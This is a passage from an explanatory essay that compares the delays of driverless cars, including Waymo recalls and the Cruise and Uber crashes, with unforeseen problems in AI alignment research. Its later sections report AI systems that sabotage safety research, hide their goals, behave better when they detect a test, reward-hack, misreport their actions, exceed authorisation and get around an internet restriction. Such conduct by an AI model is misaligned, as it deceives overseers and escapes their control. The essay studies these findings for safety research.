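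The hand-signal recall, 26E087, followed a crash in May 2026. A police officer directing traffic signalled a Waymo car to stop, and it did. AutoSpies reports that passing traffic then briefly blocked the car's view of the officer, and the car moved forward into another vehicle. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* lists what is probably the same collision, in Austin at 8 miles an hour, with no reported injuries. A human driver would know that the order still applied while the officer was out of sight. Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November.

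### What was hidden?

Anyone planning a driverless car would list roadworks, school buses, floods and police officers among the situations it must handle. Baron reports that when the freeway service opened, Waymo engineer Pierre Kreitmann told reporters that construction and police activity can be different on freeways. Dolgov said that the company had been aiming for freeways since Google started the project in 2009. Handling roadworks was therefore on the list of tasks, and much of the delay it caused arose because it was harder than expected.

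Waymo's engineers probably did not foresee the specific case of a car steering between two cones to avoid another hazard, since they would have fixed it if they had. In that respect, the failures resemble the faults that testing uncovered at the clinic.

Tekedra Mawakana, Waymo's other chief executive, called one of the school bus incidents an edge case, but Tech Brew points out that school buses are too common to qualify. Both descriptions make some sense, because common things can combine in rare ways. If a junction can have or lack each of twenty ordinary features, such as a bus, a cyclist or a broken light, there are more than a million possible combinations. A car may have met each feature thousands of times without meeting most of the combinations.

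The autumn entries, however, are poor evidence that new situations never run out. Cars were entering closed lanes in April and were still doing so in November. The type was no longer new, so a Good–Turing estimate would not have counted it. Some rare situations evidently stay difficult after engineers have found them, so a planner who allows time only for finding them will allow too little.

### Cost, regulation, publicity and caution

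Rare situations were not the only reason for the delay. When Ford gave up on Argo, Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, said that profitable, fully autonomous vehicles at scale were a long way off. GM blamed the time and money needed to expand Cruise, along with growing competition. In 2018 Waymo agreed to buy up to 62,000 minivans from Chrysler and up to 20,000 cars from Jaguar, but its driverless fleet in November 2026 was about a twentieth of that total. The California State Assembly counts 36 companies with permits to test in the state with a driver, down from a peak of 58.

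A company can leave a market because its cars do not work well enough or because they cost too much, and these reasons are hard to separate. Waymo pays for several kinds of sensors, detailed maps and staff who advise the cars remotely. Some of that spending is for handling rare situations.

Regulation is a weaker explanation for the early delays. Arizona had few rules for driverless cars when Waymo chose Phoenix for its first service, but the public waited almost two years after the launch for rides without an employee at the wheel. California's freeway ban stopped a service that was already running, but it came after the cars had repeatedly entered work zones.

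Some forecasts also served as advertising. Tesla began selling an option called "Full Self-Driving Capability" in October 2016, the same month that Musk predicted the trip to New York, and customers paid for it in advance. Promising an early date attracts money, an incentive Flyvbjerg would recognise. If Musk did not believe his own dates, missing them is weak evidence of hidden work. GM, however, spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, which suggests that it believed its forecast.

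Caution after crashes also caused delays. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber suspended its tests and sold its self-driving unit in 2020. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the system's design did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. People do that every day, so this was an omitted task rather than a rare situation.

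In a much stranger accident in October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then pulled over with her trapped underneath. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits and accused the company of misrepresenting safety information. The rare situation, the company's conduct and its financial losses could each explain Cruise's fall, because the causes worked together, as in the example of the unmapped cave in the tunnel.

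Nobody has worked out how much of the delay each of these causes explains. Rare situations probably explain most of the time between a good demonstration and a small driverless service, because Waymo had plenty of money and operated in a state that welcomed it, yet still took years. They explain less about why Ford and GM gave up, since cost seems to have mattered at least as much in those decisions.

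### Two hundred million miles

Driverless cars did arrive, but later than forecast. Waymo reports that its cars have driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver. Its robotaxis operate in 15 metropolitan areas, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026). An American who drives 13,500 miles a year for sixty years covers about 800,000 miles, so Waymo's cars have driven about 250 lifetimes' worth. If the fleet drives three million miles a week, something that happens to a person once in a lifetime of driving would happen to a Waymo almost four times a week on average.

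Kusano and colleagues, who work for Waymo, estimated in the peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (2025) that Waymo's cars had 85 percent fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than human drivers would have had on similar roads. Such crashes are rare enough that the exact percentage is uncertain. Potter notes that Waymo has more recently claimed 95 percent fewer serious crashes and 82 percent fewer crashes with injuries. The Los Angeles Times' own analysis of federal data, reported in *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026), shows that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling.

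Even 200 million miles are too few to show that driverless cars have a lower death rate than human drivers. If there had been no deaths in those miles, the formula would still allow a rate of up to 1.5 per 100 million miles, which is higher than the human rate that Kalra and Paddock used. The 2025 paper also provides little evidence about freeways, because Waymo collected the data before it offered freeway rides to the public.

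These results are consistent with the recalls. Human drivers get drunk, tired and distracted, and a car that doesn't can be much safer on average even if it makes mistakes around traffic cones that few people would make. A company can also improve its average by keeping its cars out of situations they handle badly, as Waymo did with its temporary remedies for floods and closed lanes. It can then put off solving those situations until it wants to drive in them. Musk could not take this approach because he had promised a car that could go anywhere.

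### Would a single network shorten the tail?

Early driverless cars used many separate programs, such as one to find pedestrians and another to read traffic lights. Some companies now prefer an end-to-end system, a single neural network that takes in raw sensor data and outputs steering commands. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi among them.

The best argument against finding rare situations one at a time is that nobody can collect them all. Ed Olson, the chief executive of the driverless car company May Mobility, told Tech Brew that there are so many that cars will always meet something new. A sixteen-year-old with six hours of lessons has seen very little, but can reason about an unfamiliar situation. Olson thinks a system that understood how people behave would need far less data than one that memorises examples. Jeremy Carlson, an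 analyst at S&P Global Mobility, sees this kind of reasoning as a benefit of end-to-end systems. If they are right, a company could skip much of the work of finding rare situations, just as Deep Blue's designers never had to build general intelligence.

Waymo says it tried pure end-to-end systems and found they could not meet its safety standard at the scale it operates. Engineers have trouble seeing how such a network reached a decision, so Waymo adds a separate program that checks each planned path against physical limits and traffic laws. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs its onboard software, told Axios that even the largest AI models still make things up, and that a moving car cannot try again.

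Waymo has commercial reasons to say this. Axios points out that the safety standards Waymo recommends would favour a company with years of driving data. Waymo's approach has also become somewhat more like its rivals'. It has replaced many small programs with a few large networks, and it uses a model that interprets images and text to help with unusual scenes. They now disagree mainly about whether an independent check is necessary.

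The recalls don't settle whether end-to-end learning helps or hurts. In *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, the safety researcher Philip Koopman asks whether the company's fixes keep failing because of its greater use of end-to-end learning. That is plausible, because engineers can add a line to an ordinary program, but retraining a network to avoid cones may change how it behaves elsewhere. The school bus failure could support the opposite view, because it arose between two parts of the software. A new way of predicting traffic triggered an old rule about buses, and a single network would have no such boundary.

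It is also not clear that a stricter check would have kept the cars out of the closed lanes. A rule against crossing a line of cones is easy to write, but road crews also use cones to direct traffic across lane markings and onto the wrong side of the road, so a car has to work out whether the cones are closing a lane or marking a route. Better evidence would come from an end-to-end company that ran its cars without human supervision for as many miles as Waymo has, on equally varied roads, and published every failure.

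## What new problems has alignment research met along the way?

Alignment researchers, like the engineers of driverless cars, could list many of their problems in advance, and they have been publishing such lists for about ten years. Comparing the lists with later findings gives some idea of which problems they foresaw.

### From five problems to eighteen

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) described five problems using an imaginary cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because going around it takes longer (a negative side effect). If its designers reward it for seeing no mess, it might switch off its camera (reward hacking, or earning a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score). The robot might also need more human feedback than people have time to give, try something dangerous while learning, or carry habits from an office into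 a factory where they are unsafe.

Eight years later, Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024) listed 18 challenges and more than 200 research questions in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*. Large language models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, are AI systems trained on huge amounts of text.

Much of the list's growth comes from a wider scope rather than from newly discovered problems. Five of the 18 challenges are about society, including the effects on jobs and the lack of regulation. Two more are about attackers who trick a model or tamper with its training data. The 2016 paper deliberately set aside security, economics and policy, so a fair comparison is closer to its five problems against the remaining eleven. Some of those eleven are gaps in knowledge, such as not understanding how models learn from examples in a prompt, and the 2016 list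 did not count such gaps. Amodei and colleagues also listed only a few problems that were ready for experiments, so they may already have been aware of some that they left out.

Other lists are shorter. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020) describes a 2018 scheme by Ortega and Maini with three kinds of problem, and *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes a 2022 list by Hendrycks and colleagues with four. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner chose ten failures that researchers could already measure.

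| Year | List | Entries | What each entry is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Amodei and colleagues | 5 | A problem ready for experiments |
| 2018 | Ortega and Maini | 3 | A broad kind of problem |
| 2022 | Hendrycks and colleagues | 4 | A research area |
| 2024 | Anwar and colleagues | 18 | An obstacle to making language models safe |
| 2026 | Chen and colleagues | 10 | A failure with public tests |

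The number of entries depends on how finely the authors divide the subject, as with the clinic's task list. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), for example, splits one phenomenon into eight behaviours. A larger field also has more people to write lists. Soon after one surprising result in 2025, its discoverers published *Open problems in emergent misalignment*, a list of follow-up questions about that result alone.

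Only reward hacking appears under the same name in both the 2016 and the 2026 lists. Some of the 2026 entries are new because the technology is new. One is prompt injection, in which a model obeys an instruction that someone has hidden in a document it is processing. The cleaning robot of 2016 did not read documents, so its designers had little reason to worry about this problem.

Counting entries is therefore a poor way to judge whether alignment has turned out harder than expected. Four findings from 2025 are more useful, because we can ask whether anyone had predicted each one.

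### Bad code and bad character

Developers usually train a language model on general text, then fine-tune it on a smaller set of examples that teach it how to behave. In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code also made it behave badly in conversations unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment.

Owain Evans, the paper's senior author, described the experiment on the AI safety podcast AXRP (2025). The team fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples. In each one, a user who seemed new to programming asked for code, and the assistant supplied code with a security hole without warning the user. The researchers then asked the model neutral questions, such as which historical figures it would invite to dinner. It sometimes chose ordinary heroes and sometimes leading Nazis.

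The model gave misaligned answers 6 percent of the time on questions the team had fixed in advance. The rate was 20 percent on a smaller set, but the team had chosen that set partly because it drew more misaligned answers, so 6 percent is the fairer figure. The original GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers in thousands of attempts.

Models fine-tuned on secure code gave misaligned answers only about 1 or 2 percent of the time. Most of the misalignment also disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The effect evidently depended on the assistant seeming to deceive the user, not just on its writing flawed code.

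Evans suggests that fine-tuning changes the character the model plays. Suppose the original model treats an assistant that behaves badly at every task as ten times more likely than one that behaves badly only when it writes code. Both would write the insecure code equally well, so training on it doesn't favour the second, and the first stays ten times more likely. This explains why the misbehaviour spreads, but not why the model still gives good answers most of the time. Evans says nobody has a full explanation.

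The team found the effect by accident while testing whether models can describe their own habits. Models that wrote insecure code rated themselves as poorly aligned, so Betley grew curious and asked them about other things. Evans was sceptical at first and suspected the fine-tuning had simply broken the model.

The team asked people to predict the result without telling them what had happened. In a later interview, 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans said that the people in this "little survey" did not expect it. He also knew of no earlier theory that predicted it. A small, informal survey cannot show that nobody expected the result, but the researchers were surprised by it too.

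Researchers had still predicted this general kind of result. Anwar and colleagues' 2024 list has a section on how fine-tuning generalises wrongly in unpredictable ways. A pessimist who had always expected training to have strange effects could fairly count this as one. But the category is too broad to give anyone a reason to ask a coding model about dinner parties.

Testing weaker models would probably not have helped much. Evans reports that the insecure code affected them far less, perhaps because they did not understand why it was harmful. He recalls a much higher rate of misalignment in GPT-4.1, a later and stronger model. Xenon at Hanford similarly went unnoticed until a reactor was powerful enough to reveal it. The comparison is imperfect, because researchers later found other training data that misaligned weaker models too.

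### How solid is the finding?

Later studies have complicated the idea that the model learns malice from malicious examples. *Position* (2026), which argues that research on misalignment needs stronger evidence, reports similar rates of misalignment after training on harmless but odd preferences. Among coherent answers, 5.88 percent were misaligned after training on unusual tastes in art and 4.52 percent after training on a taste for toilet humour. The model may associate odd answers with ill intent, or odd training of any kind may weaken its usual good behaviour.

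*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that small details of the training data make a large difference. At first, a few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once. The researchers then found that much of this effect came from the length of the answers in the examples. When they matched the lengths, they could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again.

The measurements also need work. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, a model's misalignment rate depends on who judges the answers, what cutoff the judge uses and which questions the researchers ask. Two models with similar rates can misbehave in quite different ways. So within two years, one accidental discovery had led to several further tasks, including building better tests for the misalignment it revealed.

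### A taste for cats, passed on in numbers

Developers often train one model on text written by another. In July 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that the model being trained can pick up a trait of the other model even when the text has no visible connection to that trait. They called this subliminal learning.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes a set-up in which researchers tell a "teacher" model that it is obsessed with cats and ask it to continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tune a "student" model on the numbers, which contain no references to cats. The student sometimes shows a preference for cats too, and not only when someone asks for its favourite animal. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 family, and also showed it in a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. They did not find it when the teacher and the student came from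 different base models.

None of the published lists seems to have predicted this. The closest entry in Anwar and colleagues' list is about whether an attacker could plant harmful knowledge by scattering it among training examples for the model to piece together. But in the cat experiment, a person reading the numbers would find nothing to piece together.

A developer who planned to keep bad traits out by removing bad text now also has to know which model wrote the text. How much this matters is unclear, because the 2026 paper's title attributes the effect to LoRA. This fine-tuning method saves compute by training a small add-on and leaving the rest of the model unchanged. If that explanation is right, developers could avoid the problem by training differently. But OpenAI does not disclose how it fine-tunes models for its customers, so outsiders cannot easily check the explanation on GPT-4o,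 where the effect was reliable.

### From cheating to sabotage

Betley's team had chosen the bad examples on purpose, so the result might have been limited to artificial experiments. In November 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported a similar effect in a setup much closer to its normal training.

As Evans told 80,000 Hours, Anthropic's researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training favours whatever earns a high score. The tasks were programming exercises, and some had loopholes that let the model score well without doing the work. The model learned to use the loopholes and also began to misbehave in ways unrelated to coding. When the researchers had it help with real safety research, it tried to sabotage the research. When asked about its goals, it sometimes planned in its written reasoning to hide that it wanted reward, and then claimed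 that it wanted to be helpful.

The first half of this was on the 2016 list, since a model that exploits a loophole is doing what the robot did with its camera. The second half was not, but by November 2025 Betley's result had made it a natural thing to look for. Anthropic's researchers, like the second clinic to connect its software to the laboratory, had this warning when they set out to test whether the effect would also occur in a realistic setting.

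Anthropic keeps some internal models that answer every request, including harmful ones, so that it can measure what its models could do without safeguards. Evans says the company later found some misalignment in these models that it had not intended and had not known about while using them.

### Models that notice the test

In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, reported on an attempt to train models not to act covertly. The training made covert actions much rarer, but the models' reasoning also included more mentions that they might be in a test. Models tend to behave better when they show this awareness, called evaluation awareness, so some of the improvement may exist only in tests.

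Suppose a model oversteps its instructions in 10 percent of real tasks but never does so when it recognises a test. If it recognises a share a of the tests,

measured rate = 10% × (1 − a)

Suppose a model misbehaves 10 percent of the time, but never when it recognises that it is being tested. Its measured rate of misbehaviour is 5 percent if it recognises half the tests, and 1 percent if it recognises nine tenths of them. A developer whose repair only made the model better at recognising tests could therefore see measured misbehaviour fall by four fifths when nothing had changed for users. In the rework cycle, that repair would be undiscovered rework, which is work counted as finished that still has to be redone.

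Of the four findings, this one was predicted most clearly. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom warned that an AI with harmful goals would have reason to behave well while people were testing it. He could not say when or in which systems this would happen, and models that merely write "this may be a test" are some way from the calculating machine he described. Developers now treat the problem as routine. When Chen and colleagues tried to improve the behaviour of larger models, they rejected any method that made the models more aware of being tested.

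### A cure that has to name the disease

*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) described a partial remedy for emergent misalignment about eight months later. The researchers added to the training examples an instruction to show the trait they wanted to avoid, then left the instruction out when they used the model.

In their simplest experiment, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinarily the model would learn both habits. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model learned to write in capitals but kept answering in English. The researchers think the instruction already accounts for the Spanish, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general habits.

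To counter emergent misalignment, researchers gave models the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training. This greatly reduced misaligned answers in models trained on insecure code, examples of reward hacking, or strange tastes in art. The models still learned the narrow habit in each case, such as writing insecure code. Early results also suggested that the method limits subliminal learning, which had first been reported about three months earlier.

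The instruction's wording has to describe the problem. A similar sentence that mentioned coding but no fault had no effect. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model to misbehave only when a secret marker appeared in the user's message. An instruction that mentioned "an unusual token" worked even though it did not identify the marker, but a general instruction about being evil was much less effective. Developers can therefore use the method without predicting the exact problem, as long as they predict what kind of problem it will be.

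The protection is also incomplete. Telling an inoculated model "You write insecure code" could still bring out broad misalignment, even though that sentence did not appear in training and concerns only bad code. Tan and colleagues could not explain this. They tested GPT-4.1, its smaller version and two Qwen models. Newer systems had overtaken all four by late 2026, so the results do not establish whether the method works in later models.

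### OpenAI's four-year target

Few people have put a date on solving alignment as a whole. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, within four years. OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team planned to build an automated researcher about as good as a human one and have many copies of it do the rest of the research.

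Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company broke up the team, which had lasted less than a year. Leike wrote that safety had taken second place to products. The four-year deadline the team set, July 2027, has not yet passed.

OpenAI called the goal ambitious and did not promise to succeed, so July 2027 is better read as a target than as a forecast. Missing it would be weak evidence of hidden subproblems. The work may have been harder than the team expected, but the company also abandoned its planned approach, much as Ford and General Motors did with driverless cars.

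### Ten failures, each in two days

The idea of an automated researcher continued after the team ended. In March 2026, Zhang, Sleight and Benton's *A3* presented an AI agent that reduced failures such as sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users when they are wrong. Chen and colleagues went further in an August study, done in a fellowship programme at Anthropic.

For each of their ten failures, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the research literature, proposed ways to retrain a small model, tried them and shared the results. Each attempt had about 30 minutes of training on one processor, and the search lasted up to 48 hours. The researchers measured success on a test by

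share of the gap closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that improves from 0.6 to 0.9 has closed 75 percent of the gap to a perfect score. For each failure, the researchers combined the scores from several tests using an average that drops to zero if the model does not improve on any one of the tests.

The agents reduced all ten failures but eliminated none. According to Anthropic, they closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap on each. In all ten cases the improvement carried over to a test the agents had never seen, and it held in models up to 4.7 times larger.

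The agents also beat 28 experienced safety researchers, who covered seven of the ten failures and had up to eight hours each. On deception, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap on average, compared with 20 percent for the human proposals. But the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison.

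The researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged a model's other abilities, but their samples were so small that this check usually caught only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. It missed a decline in the ability to follow instructions, which fell in all ten cases, and by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Each drop was small enough to be chance, but ten in the same direction probably were not.

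Reward hacking also occurred among the researchers' own agents. A monitoring program found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent reran the same method to try to get a better score by chance.

In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 retrained an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, it closed 65 percent of the gap, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. It needed only about 2,400 examples. However, the score came from the same kind of automated audit that Sonnet had been trying to improve results on, so it is less convincing than the tests on unseen material.

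All of this concerns failures that somebody had already named and built a test for. Chen and colleagues point out that their agents have nothing to work on when a failure is new or too rare to have a test. The researchers also did not check whether the improvements last after a developer trains the model for other tasks. The method could make work on known problems much faster, but it offers little help in finding new ones.

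### The release that OpenAI shelved

A month later, OpenAI gave an example of an improvement that did not carry over from one model to the next. On 28 September 2026, it said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes misreported what it had done, and it went beyond what users had authorised without checking with them.

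The problem seems to have come partly from an attempt to solve a different one. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had improved on "laziness", the tendency to give up when a task gets difficult. OpenAI had to balance that persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. Both problems were familiar, but the difficulty was in solving them together, as with Waymo's school bus failure.

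OpenAI's tests found this problem before release. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that the company will keep the underlying model and train it further, so most of the work is not lost.

Other problems got past the tests or appeared before testing began. On 20 September a different OpenAI model, still in training, got around a restriction on its internet access. Mint reports that monitoring software alerted staff after 15 minutes and that the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then paused training and most other use of its most capable models until it had added safeguards.

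Anthropic had a similar experience with models it had already audited. In September, after reviewing security incidents involving its models, it wrote that its pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment this severe. It could not find a single root cause, although the faulty reasoning behind the incidents had become less common in its newer models. It has since added tests for these behaviours, including a security exercise that the model can solve only by going outside the permitted targets.

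## Does alignment's open-endedness make hidden subproblems especially likely?

The clinic's manager will know the software project is finished when the receptionists are booking every appointment in the new system, but alignment researchers have no comparable sign that their work is done.

A problem is open-ended if its list of requirements may grow as work proceeds. Calling alignment open-ended doesn't by itself show that it is full of hidden subproblems, because people call it that for at least four different reasons, and not all of them imply that new problems will keep coming.

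### Four ways to be open-ended

Researchers disagree about what would count as finishing. In his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, Eliezer Yudkowsky says he would accept a powerful AI that had less than a 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith also requires that people be able to get a significant portion of the benefits of superintelligent AI. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* suggests that developers of early systems may manage without a solution, provided they can catch a misaligned model and correct it.

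Because alignment is open-ended, nobody can say how many problems remain, and people may add requirements as they go. The open-endedness does not create problems by itself. Companies that build driverless cars are better off because they can compare their cars' crash rates with those of human drivers.

Developers also cannot write down everything they want. They give a model examples or scores, and several goals may fit these equally well. *IABIED Book Review*, which assesses Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes an AI trained to collect a coin that was always at the end of a video game level. When the researchers moved the coin, the AI still ran to the end and rarely got it. Moving the coin around during training would have helped, but only if someone had thought to do it. When a goal is incomplete, we should therefore expect a new problem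 whenever the system meets a situation that its training did not settle. If the kinds of situation stay the same, these discoveries should become rarer, just as a fuzzer finds new bugs less often the longer it runs. The goals of driving are incomplete too, but traffic law fills many of the gaps.

A third difficulty is that developers keep replacing the models that researchers study. Yudkowsky argues that a more intelligent system has new options, so a problem may appear only at a high level of intelligence, or return after a patch had suppressed it. Soares warns of a "sharp left turn", in which a system's growing capability breaks many of the properties that had kept it aligned. If they are right, each more capable model will bring new problems, even if few remained in the previous one. Roads change much more slowly, although Waymo's software updates did introduce a new fault with school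 buses.

Lastly, a model may behave differently because someone is testing it. If it does, researchers miss some problems and may find them only after release. Yudkowsky adds that if developers train a model against a detector of bad thoughts, they partly select for bad thoughts that are harder to detect.

These properties can affect the record differently. Suppose, for example, the first model has 16 alignment problems, and researchers find and fix eight of them before the next model arrives.

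| What happens next | Problems found in models 1 to 4 | Problems left after model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| No new problems arise, and researchers find half of those left each time | 8, 4, 2, 1 | 1 |
| Each new model adds eight problems, and researchers find half of the total each time | 8, 8, 8, 8 | 8 |
| Each new model adds eight problems, but newer models hide more of them | 8, 4, 2, 1 | 25 |

If researchers found eight problems, then four, then two, then one, they could not tell from those counts whether they had almost finished or were falling further behind.

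### Learning how hard a problem is by failing at it

Yudkowsky's pessimism rests partly on a view of how people learn. The original 2022 text of *AGI Ruin* describes young scientists who start on a problem optimistically, find it far harder than they expected, and become cynical veterans. The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, for example, expected a well-chosen group to make a significant advance in artificial intelligence in one summer. Yudkowsky thinks the first major failure in alignment could kill everyone, leaving no veterans, so he advises researchers to adopt the veterans' pessimism now.

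That is good advice if most problems like alignment turn out harder than they look, but people also remember unexpectedly hard problems better than ones that went smoothly. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that Yudkowsky's account of research is not grounded in the history of science. He also thinks people have put so little effort into alignment that nobody yet knows how hard it is.

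Yudkowsky roughly estimates that about half of the alignment problems of superintelligence would first appear after systems began behaving well in order to deceive their developers. He reasons that if the problems are ordered by when they would appear as systems became more capable, someone with no idea where deception comes in the order should guess the middle. This guess is weak, because if every position is equally likely, there is a one in four chance that less than a quarter of the problems come after deception, and the same chance that more than three quarters do.

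Christiano objects that researchers can study deception in advance. He argues that if they solve it, they can then study the later problems, and if they don't, the later problems make no difference because everyone will already be dead. This answers the fear that deception would hide every other problem, but it doesn't reduce the number of later problems, and it works only if they appear slowly enough to study.

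Yudkowsky expects many of these subproblems to appear at almost the same time, after a sharp gain in capability. His example is human evolution. For a long time, the desires that evolution gave people led them to have children. Then people invented contraception and much else in a very short time, and several of the links between desire and reproduction broke at once. Christiano thinks animal breeding is a better comparison, because a breeder can check the results and adjust. He also points out that developers train their systems continuously as capability increases, so they don't have to rely on one big leap from weak systems to strong ones.

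Yudkowsky and Soares also expect the work to take longer as a result. According to *Brainstorm of things that could force an AI team to burn*, they think the first developers of general AI will run into many difficulties, in effect hidden subproblems, that force them to stop and redesign large parts of the system. A careful group would therefore need a lead of more than a year over its rivals.

### Rockets, reactors and neural networks

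In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares compare alignment to engineering fields in which one small oversight can be ruinous. Engineers can only approximate the conditions a space probe will meet, and usually cannot repair it after launch. Nuclear reactor operators must keep a reaction within a narrow range, although it can change faster than they can respond. Computer security experts face attackers who search for the one case the designers missed.

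*IABIED Book Review* also summarises the reply that neural networks are much more forgiving than rockets. Researchers can often swap neighbouring layers of a language model with little loss of performance. Larger networks tend to be more robust, whereas adding parts to a machine usually gives it more ways to fail.

Both comparisons seem partly right. A network that tolerates damage probably won't fail completely because of one small flaw, the way Ariane 5 did. But these tests measure average performance, and edge cases hardly affect an average. Waymo's cars crashed much less often than human drivers but still drove into closed lanes. Attackers make averages even less useful, and *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) lists robustness against them among the challenges researchers have not fully solved.

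### Are the hard parts still to come?

Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that looks for weaknesses in the company's alignment work, thinks most current models are pretty well aligned. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, from late 2025, he argues that this success is weak evidence about the future, because developers have so far faced only easy versions of the problem.

One hard part of alignment is supervising a system that is smarter than its supervisors. If people can read what a model did and judge whether it was acceptable, they can correct it and try again. Hubinger wrote that people could still do this with the models of the time. Another is making sure a model behaves well for the right reasons, so that it also behaves well when nobody can check. In early 2024 he had listed three ways this might go wrong and estimated how likely each was to become a catastrophe.

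| How a model might become misaligned | Chance of catastrophe, early 2024 | Hubinger's view in late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Training it to predict huge amounts of text is enough | 5–10% | Looks increasingly unlikely; now 1–5% |
| Reinforcement learning brings out a misaligned character | 10–15% | Has happened, but in forms that are easy to detect |
| Training on long-term tasks rewards gaining power | 20–25% | Developers have hardly met it, and it worries him most |

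The last of these begins with a commercial incentive. A company may want an AI that can run a business for years, and collecting money and influence helps with almost any such task. Enough training on these tasks could produce a system with long-term goals of its own. The system would then have a reason to fake good behaviour so that its developers would not change those goals, and once it did, training would no longer correct them.

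Hubinger's probabilities are personal judgements, and his argument is mainly about the size of known problems, not about hidden ones. He and his colleagues wrote about this danger in 2019, so dealing with it is a listed task, however hard it proves, like "search faster" in computer chess. Overseeing smarter systems is also listed. Researchers may still discover many unlisted tasks when they attempt either one.

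His evidence is also consistent with an easier future, since developers who have not met the hard parts cannot know from experience that those parts are hard. A commenter on *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* goes further, arguing that developers have already learned something about them. Pessimists once expected intelligent machines to pursue a goal ruthlessly, but language models turned out much more like people. On this view, turning such a model into a ruthless planner would take a great deal of training on long-term tasks. Hubinger's lower figure for text prediction reflects a similar lesson, and shows that lists of alignment problems can include unnecessary work.

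### When there may be no second try

Late discoveries would be less worrying if developers could always try again. Yudkowsky thinks that with unlimited retries, people would find out within a hundred years which ideas work. He fears the "first critical try", which Carlsmith's *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* ties to the first moment, if there is one, when AIs could kill or disempower everyone if they tried.

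Suppose 20 hidden problems remain at that moment, each with an independent 5 percent chance of causing an irreversible disaster. The chance of avoiding disaster is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent. If researchers had found and solved half of the problems beforehand, it would be 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent. Finding a problem early saves the clinic some time and money, but here it would reduce the risk of an irreversible disaster.

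Irreversibility makes missing a hidden subproblem more harmful, though it doesn't make such subproblems more common. It also prevents engineers from finding them by running a system, seeing it fail and fixing it, which is how many are found. DuPont learned how much xenon mattered when its reactor stopped, and it solved the problem by adding fuel. Similarly, Adler's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* points out that a failed Mars landing sets engineers back hundreds of millions of dollars and a few years, but they can then try again.

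Yudkowsky and Soares explain in *A Closer Look at Before and After*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, why tests on weaker systems may not be enough. Suppose people want to know whether their colleague Bob would make a safe dictator. They let him play dictator of a small town, and he behaves well. But Bob knows the townspeople could still stop him, so the test shows little about what he would do with an army. Yudkowsky and Soares also point to Newton's mechanics, which passed a vast number of tests but fails at speeds close to the speed of light. One of the few early warnings was a tiny discrepancy in the orbit of Mercury.

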